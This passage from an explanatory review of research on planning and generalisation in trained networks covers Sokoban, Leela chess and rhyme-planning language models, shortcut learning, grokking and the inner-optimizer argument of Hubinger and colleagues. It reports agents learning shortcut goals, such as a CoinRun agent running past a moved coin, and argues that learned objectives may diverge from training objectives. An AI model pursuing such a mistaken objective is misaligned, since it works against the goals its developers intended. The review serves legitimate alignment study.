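Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. After training on 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller network, with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. With only 1,000 levels, networks did worse even on the training levels. The researchers suggest that a large collection contains enough easy levels for an agent to progress gradually to harder ones. When levels had seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the larger network's success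 rate fell by 3.5 points, compared with 18.5 for the smaller one.

### Reading the plan and changing it

These tests measure only behaviour, so a rich enough set of heuristics might pass them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the activations inside a network of the same design. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe used only the network's activations for that square, yet it did far better than a similar probe that used the board itself.

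The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle usually examine fewer positions than one long search. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became better predictions of what it later did.

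To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the activations so that squares on the short route encoded "never" and the first square of the long route encoded the direction of the detour. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the levels by taking the long route, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. In similar levels with a short and a long route for pushing a box, it used the long route in 80.6%, compared with 4.1% after random changes.

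The routes also appeared at about the same time as the benefit from extra thinking. Bush and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read the routes in a copy, the more additional levels that copy tended to solve when given time to think.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high value in a "down" channel means the agent or a box will move down from that square. If a box has to go two squares down and then two right, the network represents this with high values in a "down" channel at the first two squares of the route and in a "right" channel at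 the next two. Separate long-term channels store moves for later, for example when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

A plan starts as short segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Small sets of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these segments. When the "right" channel has a high value at one square, one kernel raises the value one square further right, where the push would leave the box. Others extend a route around a corner or backwards from a target. The kernels for turning are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight where it can. Together, the kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model.

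Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the kernels spread back along a blocked route. This cancels the route's last few steps so that an alternative can grow. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for the two directions suppress each other, and soon only the one with the slightly higher value stays active. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

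Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers made the extension kernels 1.4 times stronger, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The same kinds of channels and kernels appeared in four other networks that they trained from different starting parameters, so the mechanism wasn't specific to one training run.

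### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. It normally combines its network with a tree search much like KataGo's. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network alone produces its move probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

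Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

The network keeps separate activations for each square. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6. The study gives three lines of evidence for this kind of influence:

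- **Activations.** The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying those for the square of the third move, such as h4, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares averaged only 0.55.
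- **Attention heads.** One head in layer 12 often copies information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, blocking this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, which would reduce 50% to 18%. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, and seem to help work out what the piece could do after the third move.
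- **Probes.** A probe could identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters.

The experiments that altered the network provide causal evidence that it uses future moves. However, they apply to difficult tactical puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle, but the signal for the seventh was weak. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two.

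The opponent's replies had little direct effect in either study unless they landed on a square the player was also using. Probes still found information about these replies, so the network may use it less directly. Cruz also acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results. For example, the same head in layer 12 responds to particular arrangements of squares wherever they occur in a sequence, and it matters most when checkmate is near.

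Other chess networks may look ahead too. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on evaluations from Stockfish, another strong chess program. It plays well without an added tree search. According to Jenner and colleagues, its design and strength are similar to those of Leela's network, so it could have learned look-ahead as well. "Without search" describes only the program around the network. The network's own layers might still search, or they might rely on a very large collection of heuristics, and its strength alone doesn't show which.

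### Correct moves that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network sometimes works out the right move and then plays a different one. They checked which move the network favoured at each stage by skipping the remaining layers. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

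Look-ahead worked much as usual in the puzzles the network failed to solve. The square of the third move still influenced the network's choice of first move, and probes could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. In its later layers, it increasingly favoured moves that protected its king and reduced the opponent's threats.

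Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this preference caused the mistakes by steering the network, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations. Their pattern reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

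The training objective favored the winning moves over the quiet ones. Leela's network learns to predict how often a tree search visits each move, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move. The puzzle positions probably never occurred in training, so getting them wrong didn't increase the network's training loss. Similar sacrifices presumably occurred now and then, and a network that relied on its look-ahead in those positions would have scored slightly higher. If so, this is a missed case, and rarity is a plausible cause, as it was for the rings that KataGo misjudges.

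Removing the last layer would not fix the problem, because moves taken from the layer before it earned a tournament rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the whole network. The general solution would keep the caution that helps in most positions and drop it when look-ahead has found a win. Leela's network has learned both caution and look-ahead but doesn't always combine them correctly.

### Planned rhymes

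*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, could choose a rhyme before starting a line of verse rather than only when it reached the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for another candidate, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

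When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting a feature for "green" made the model end with that word, although it doesn't rhyme. The model had therefore chosen a word in advance and fitted the line to it. By contrast, the same model adds numbers with two fixed pathways. But the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model.

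Later tests disagree about how common such planning is. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, improvised on a poem for which Claude had planned. Gemma did plan in some programming tasks, but sometimes towards a wrong answer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded in *What's the plan?* that such planning is universal. They altered activations at the end of a poem's first line to encourage a different rhyme. In one example, this changed Gemma2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

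The disagreement depends partly on what counts as planning. Changing the activations for the last word of the first line would change the rhyme even if the model only looked back at that word when it needed a rhyme. A stricter test is whether the words leading up to the rhyme already prepare for it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had each model complete what was left. All the models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance. The poem's subject could explain some of this, since a first line ending in "night" makes a second line about darkness more likely.

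In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found little preparation for the rhyme. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme often changed the last word and some of the words before it, but those earlier words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models typically retrieved the sound to match from the first line when they were near the end of the second.

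The same models did plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model regularly chose "an" when it was needed. In the three largest models, strengthening the features for the planned word corrected many of the mistakes with "an", and removing those features caused new ones.

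Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information a model holds from information it uses. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then replaced these activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. The estimate for Gemma is imprecise because it rests on only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

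Planning ahead for a rhyme therefore seems real but uneven among these models. None of the tests included a current leading model, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size.

### Do these networks search for the best plan?

The table compares the evidence with the parts of the definition of an inner optimizer.

| Network | Represents future steps | Considers several candidates | Evaluates them | Has an internal objective |
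|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Yes, through local values | Arguably |
| Leela's policy network | Yes, in tactical puzzles | Some evidence | Unclear | Not shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, for rhymes | Some evidence | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes, in some programming tasks | Yes, in some cases | Unclear | Not shown |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes, for rhymes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
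| Qwen-3 14B | Yes, over short distances | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the values in its plan channels act as an internal objective, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the route with the higher value. This objective differs slightly from the training reward, because the reward subtracts a little for every step while the channel values don't depend on a route's length. The network usually prefers shorter routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer ticks, before a longer route can form. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

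Whether these values amount to an objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The network uses the same numbers to store the plan and to rate it, and nobody has found a separate part that scores complete plans. The values count as an objective if an objective can consist of many local values that together favour routes to the targets, but not if it has to be applicable to any finished plan.

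Leela's network has a second output that predicts who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the player's chances higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. But it rates only the position the network receives, so comparing two moves requires running the network again on each resulting position. Leela's tree search does this from outside the network. Researchers haven't shown that the policy network makes a similar comparison within a single pass.

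The language-model results fit the definition less closely, because a model can settle on a rhyme in advance without comparing it with others. Claude had more than one candidate rhyme active at the line break, but researchers haven't shown that it rated them against an internal objective.

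## What distinguished the cases where training found a general solution?

The network that learned to plan in Sokoban differed from the Pong agents in several ways. It trained on 900,000 levels, it could run its layers several times before each move, and one wrong push could make a level unsolvable. Comparing the two can't show which differences mattered. Experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed are better evidence, and most of them test the variety of the training data or the length of training.

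### More levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment of this kind. Its CoinRun agents each trained for 256 million steps, on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. The levels had different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was always at the far right. The researchers tested agents with two networks, the small one from DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA, on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents completed.

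| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks completed almost every training level but only two-thirds of the new ones, so they must have relied on details of the particular levels. With 8,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on training levels. The small network's gap between the two also shrank, but partly because it did worse on the training levels, so a small gap alone doesn't show that an agent plays well.

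The number of levels needed depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, the gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 levels and closed only at about 128,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) ran the same kind of test on the 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also removed the variety by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game, where an agent reaches the second level only by completing the first. In most games the agents seemed to become competent at the first several levels. When the researchers drew the levels at random instead, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. The games and rewards were the same in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that a lack of variety can by itself produce a narrow solution.

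Training on a wider variety of levels can also improve an agent's performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. The researchers think a larger set contains more easy levels that prepare the agent for hard ones. Guez and colleagues suggested the same explanation for Sokoban.

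### More tasks

The levels of a game all share the same rules. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether variety can also teach a model to solve new tasks, each with its own rule. The rule was a hidden list of eight weights that turned eight input numbers into an output, with some random noise added. A transformer received up to 16 examples in its prompt and had to predict the next output. Training used a fixed number of tasks but an endless supply of new examples of each.

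A transformer can solve these problems in two ways. It can memorise the weights of every training task and use those that best fit the examples, or it can use ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the weights from the examples alone. Suppose each task has only one weight, the training tasks have weights of 1 and 4, and the prompt shows that an input of 1 gave 2.1 and an input of 2 gave 3.9. The memorising method settles on a weight of 1, because 4 fits even worse, and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression gives

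*w* = (1 × 2.1 + 2 × 3.9) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 1.89,

where 0.25 is the variance of the noise, and predicts 5.7.

The memorising method has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so the objective favours it. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like this method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, more examples per task made the transformer less like ridge regression, while above it, more examples made it more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as possible.

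Training produced the general solution here even though a narrow one would have scored higher, probably because the narrow solution had become too complicated. A smaller transformer needed fewer tasks to reach the general solution, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096. Weight decay also lowered the threshold, but it made the predictions less accurate. The number of tasks required was modest. Doubling the number of weights per task roughly doubled the threshold, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

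### Longer training

Length of training can matter as much as variety. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, such as division modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the possible problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on the other half. The researchers named this delayed generalisation grokking.

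More training data shortened the delay before the networks generalised. But for one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks memorised the answers and did not generalise within the 100,000 steps allowed, even with 95% of the problems in the training set.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the angles using trigonometry, and picks the answer whose angle matches the total. The main network in the study uses five circles at once. A candidate answer *c* for the sum *a* + *b* scores

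cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

on each circle, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The correct answer scores 1 on all five. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle, which is almost as good, but −0.99 on the second. If the circles counted equally, the correct answer would total 5 and the wrong one about 1.4. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error rose sharply, and when they removed everything else, it fell by 70%.

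The network had memorised its training set, 30% of the possible sums, by epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through that set). The circle method then grew steadily until about epoch 9,400, while the error on new sums hardly changed. The network started to get new sums right only when it lost its memorised answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The jump in test accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change.

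### The cost of memorising

Training can change a network's method even after the network gets every training example right, according to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). The training objective still rewards more confident answers, which usually take larger parameters, but weight decay penalises large parameters. Training therefore favours the more efficient method, meaning the one that produces the most confidence from the smallest parameters. Memorising gets less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store every new example, while the circle method's efficiency stays the same. Above some critical amount of data, the circle method is more efficient, and the network ends up using it even though that method takes longer to learn.

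This theory predicts that a network can also lose a general solution. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add correctly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on other sums fell from 100% to almost zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the critical size. Slow learning can't explain the loss, because the networks already had the general method and were given no new examples. The researchers also trained 200 networks from scratch on slightly more data than the critical size, and at least six ended with middling accuracy, as though the two methods were evenly matched.

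The theory is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example, but the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic generalised only with weight decay or another form of regularisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has some tendency towards efficient solutions.

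Predictions of how long the delay lasts are also only approximate. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the delay from the time weight decay takes to shrink the parameters from a memorising solution to a general one. Other things being equal, doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks with 384 combinations of settings and found a smaller effect, equivalent to a cut of about 36% for each doubling. Doubling the amount of data made generalisation come about four times sooner, and doubling the width of the network made it come only about 1.2 times sooner.

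### When longer training favours memorising

In other experiments, longer training has moved networks away from a general solution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on the regression problem and two similar ones. In one of the similar problems, the model sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It can memorise the mixture in every training urn and work out which urn the balls came from, or it can count the colours so far, which also works for new urns. With a moderate number of training urns, the transformers first counted colours and later switched to memorising.

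The researchers explain this as a trade between error and complexity. In a slightly simplified form, their equation for the log odds that a network memorises is

γ*N*^(1 − α) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*.

*N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising method's error is on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The complexity estimate for each method is the size of a compressed file containing a program for the method and its data. The constants γ and α describe how quickly training responds to the difference in error. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network uses the simpler, general method. As *N* grows, the lower error of the memorising method counts for more.

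More tasks delay the switch, because the memorising method becomes more complex and its advantage in error shrinks. If α is 0.5, for example, the switch comes when *N* reaches (Δ*K*/(γΔ*L*))², so doubling the complexity penalty Δ*K* and halving the error advantage Δ*L* would make it take 16 times as long. With enough tasks, the switch might never happen.

With three fitted constants, the equation predicted the transformers' behaviour very well across many combinations of training time and number of tasks. It also casts doubt on the conclusion by Raventós and colleagues that, in regression, further training above the threshold only strengthens the general method. They had found that training a small transformer four times as long did not move its threshold. In the urn task, however, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many urns. The threshold may therefore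 depend partly on training time.

The general method was the simpler one in both grokking and the urn task, but longer training favoured it only in grokking. In modular addition, the network memorised first because that was quicker to learn, but memorising had no lasting advantage in error, and the general method took over with more training. In the urn task, the network learned the general method first and later shifted to memorising, which gave lower error. Whether more training helps depends on which solution the network learns first and which one scores better in the end.

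Larger networks generalised better in Procgen, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, apparently because their bias toward simple solutions is weaker.

### An open-ended range of tasks

DeepMind took variety much further in XLand, a simulated 3D world whose software generates both the surroundings and the games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on a selection of these games, which changed in response to the agents' performance. Each generation of agents also learned from the best agent of the previous one. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held back from training, and no human could do those tasks either.

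*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced an agent called AdA and a version of XLand whose tasks can require experimentation or tool use. AdA may attempt a task several times. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can use what it learned in earlier ones. It was trained to adapt to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as a person would.

No fixed routine could suit all the tasks, so this training rewards finding out what works. But the agents also had memory, a particular learning method and a carefully chosen sequence of tasks. Their success shows what this combination can achieve, while the Procgen and regression experiments are better evidence for the effect of variety alone. The held-back games came from the same generator as the training games, so testing on them could not reveal a shortcut that works throughout XLand.

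### Variety that leaves a shortcut intact

In CoinRun, a shortcut can survive a lot of variety in the levels. The agents that did well on thousands of new levels had learned to run and jump through unfamiliar layouts, but the coin was at the far right of all those levels, as it had been in training. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent ran straight past the coin unless it happened to touch it. It got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive than the baseline.

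The efficiency argument explains why so many levels made no difference. Memorising takes more capacity with every new level, but "go right" takes the same capacity for 100,000 levels as for 100. Adding levels of the same kind therefore pushes training away from memorising, but not away from a shortcut that works in all of them.

A small amount of the right variety was far more effective. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels, which would be only 2,000 in a set of 100,000, and moving it in a larger share helped even more. The share required differs between games and training methods, as the cheese mazes showed.

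Training on varied levels may even be a precondition for this kind of failure, because an agent needs the skill to handle new levels before it can competently pursue the wrong goal in them. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise a series of moves and fails when the level changes.

Their game of keys and chests shows the same thing with a less obvious shortcut. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes varied in layout but always had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Varying the layout during training had never tested whether the agent would collect keys that earned it nothing.

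The researchers could easily correct the failure in CoinRun because they knew which shortcut to break. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train, without reward, in levels where the coin had been moved away from the end. Even this agent had to encounter such levels.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases on five factors. "Costly mistakes" means that one wrong step can ruin the rest of an attempt, and "one pass" means that the network runs through its layers once for each answer or move.

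| Case | Learned solution | Varied instances | Shortcut left available | Room for step-by-step computation | Costly mistakes | Accurate training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Narrow | Few | Opponent's paddle | One pass | No | Yes |
| CoinRun, coin at the end | General skills, narrow goal | Many | "Go right" | One pass | Yes | Yes |
| CoinRun, coin moved in 2% of levels | Much more general | Many | "Go right", but it sometimes fails | One pass | Yes | Yes |
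| KataGo and rings | Narrow | Many, but few rings | Misjudgement that rarely loses in self-play | One pass plus search | In play | Mostly |
| ImageNet classifiers | Partly narrow | Many | Local patterns and backgrounds | One pass | No | Mostly |
| Pneumonia detector | Narrow | Many | The hospital | One pass | No | No, it rewarded the hospital cue |
| Arithmetic in Llama3-8B | Many heuristics | Many | Partial rules | One pass | No | Mostly |
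| Train puzzles, original checker | Partly narrow | Many | Listing the trains | Written reasoning | No | No |
| Train puzzles, corrected checker | No sign of listing | Many | None from listing | Written reasoning | No | Yes |
| Modular addition | General after long training | Many | Memorising, at a high cost | One pass | No | Yes |
| Regression with many tasks | General | Many | Memorising, at a high cost | One pass | No | Yes |
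| Sokoban | General, with planning | Many | Simple rules that often fail | Repeated passes | Yes | Yes |
| Leela's policy network | Mostly general | Many | Cautious moves | One pass through 15 layers | In play | Mostly |

Controlled experiments in games, regression and arithmetic suggest that varied training instances help produce a general solution. Removing the shortcut can also help. Moving the coin corrected CoinRun agents, and hiding the opponent's position from some Pong agents made them follow the ball. In the orbit experiments, cutting the context to two positions made curve-fitting harder and the force easier to recover. But removing a shortcut doesn't always help, since some two-layer networks learned parity better when a shortcut was useful.

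The most direct evidence that the accuracy of the training signal matters is the corrected checker for the train puzzles, though there was only one training run per checker. The pneumonia study adds some support, because networks did better at a new hospital when the researchers balanced the disease rates in the training data.

The evidence on step-by-step computation is mixed. The larger Sokoban network did much better on new levels than the smaller one, but it had more layers as well as more passes per move, so the passes may not explain the difference. The trained network did better when given extra passes, which shows that it could use more computation, but not that it needed more passes during training to learn to plan. The modular addition and regression cases show that a network can learn a general method with one pass when the method needs few steps.

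The argument that serious mistakes lead training to find a general solution rests on comparing Sokoban with very different tasks. KataGo can lose a whole game by misjudging one ring of stones, and a CoinRun agent can die from one bad jump, yet both learned narrow solutions. A more direct test would be to let the Sokoban player pull boxes as well as push them, so that fewer mistakes are permanent, and check whether the same kind of network still forms routes before it moves. Pulling would also make the levels easier, so they would need more boxes or walls to keep the difficulty about the same.

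## Why was optimization pressure expected to produce inner optimizers?

In 2019, before most of the evidence from Sokoban, chess and language models existed, Hubinger and colleagues made a purely theoretical case for expecting strong training to produce inner optimizers. They gave no example of a trained network, because they expected inner optimizers mainly in more advanced systems and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. Their two main arguments were about varied environments and simplicity, and they used human evolution as a precedent.

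The question matters because an inner optimizer's objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for routes to red objects. Because it would plan its behaviour from that objective, it could pursue red objects skilfully in buildings it had never seen.

### Optimizing in training or in use

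The first argument starts from the hypothesis that good performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Picking one policy out of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits.

Training can do the optimization in advance, by producing a network whose responses are already finely tuned, or the trained network can do some of it by searching for a good action in each new situation. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so searching doesn't help. In a varied environment, training has to divide its optimization among all the situations that might occur, while a network that searches can focus its optimization on the one it faces.

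Hubinger and colleagues express this in a toy model. Suppose an environment has *N* different instances, such as the levels of a game, and each needs a completely different policy. The other terms are:

- *P*, the total optimization that training supplies, in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps
- *x*, the optimization that the trained network does for itself in each instance
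- *f*(*x*), the part of *P* that training has to spend to produce a network capable of that much optimization.

The rest of the budget, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning the network's responses and has to be divided among the *N* instances. Each instance therefore receives a total of

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

The model assumes that training settles on the value of *x* that makes this total as large as possible, without *f*(*x*) exceeding *P*.

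The model doesn't specify *f*, so as an example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000. Raising *x* by a small amount adds that amount to the second term and subtracts about 2*x*/*N* times as much from the first. The best value of *x* is therefore *N*/2, up to a maximum of 100, which uses up the whole budget.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
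|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 20 instances, a network that doesn't search is only about 1% worse off than one that does. Search contributes more of the optimization than tuning once there are about 116 instances, and all of it once there are 200. With 1,000 instances, a network that relies on tuned responses gets a tenth of the optimization that a searching network gets.

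This result depends on every instance needing a distinct policy. If one rule works in all of them, training can put all its optimization into that rule. *N* is then effectively 1, however many levels there are, and the best *x* falls back to 0.5. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that *N* is hard to define, since levels can differ in detail but share broad features. They also assume that the amount of optimization needed to produce a search procedure doesn't depend on *N*, because search works in much the same way everywhere. They say the model rests on "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

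In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks would gain little from search, because developers spent far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favoured tuned heuristics. Go and chess seemed to be exceptions, because the best programs used a hand-written tree search. They wrote that if developers could train an ordinary DQN agent to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

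Leela's policy network partly supports this, because it looks ahead in tactical puzzles, but researchers haven't shown that it searches. It also learned by predicting the choices of a tree search, whereas a DQN agent would have to learn from the results of its own games.

### Search as a short description

The second argument can apply even when training contains only one instance. Some tasks require a complicated policy, but training tends to favour simple solutions. A search procedure can encode a complicated policy compactly, because the network stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. The search can also identify which features of a situation matter when the situation arises, so the network needs less stored knowledge.

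Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that receives a long, complicated maze and has to output a route through it. If the route has 10,000 left-or-right choices, the network could store every turn in 10,000 bits. Suppose a general path-finding program takes 3,000 bits, whatever the size of the maze. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might then produce the path-finder, which could solve any maze even though the network had trained on only one.

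This saving is possible only if the task has a structure that search can use. Go positions vary widely, but the same kind of tree search works for all of them. A network that has to memorise labels for random noise gains nothing from search, because the labels have no shorter description.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that tasks involving people may encourage inner optimizers. People often choose between options, so a network that predicts their behaviour may need to reproduce something like the way they choose, and could then use it for its own choices. This could apply to training on text written by people. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the general argument and extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

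### Brains as a precedent

Evolution favours organisms that pass on more of their genes. Many organisms, such as plants, respond to their surroundings with fixed heuristics. Human brains can also plan, so people can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat evolution as a base optimizer and human brains as inner optimizers it produced.

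They argue that natural environments are so varied that evolution could give plants only fairly simple responses, while an animal with a nervous system can use what it senses to work out a suitable response on the spot.

The precedent also shows that the two objectives can diverge. People pursue their own aims, and some decide not to have children. *Deep Learning for Physicists* adds the example of a taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition but now makes people overweight.

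Hubinger and colleagues present evolution as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the analogy to withstand close scrutiny. One important difference they note is that evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, and this creates pressure to describe the brain compactly. Gradient descent sets each parameter of a network directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

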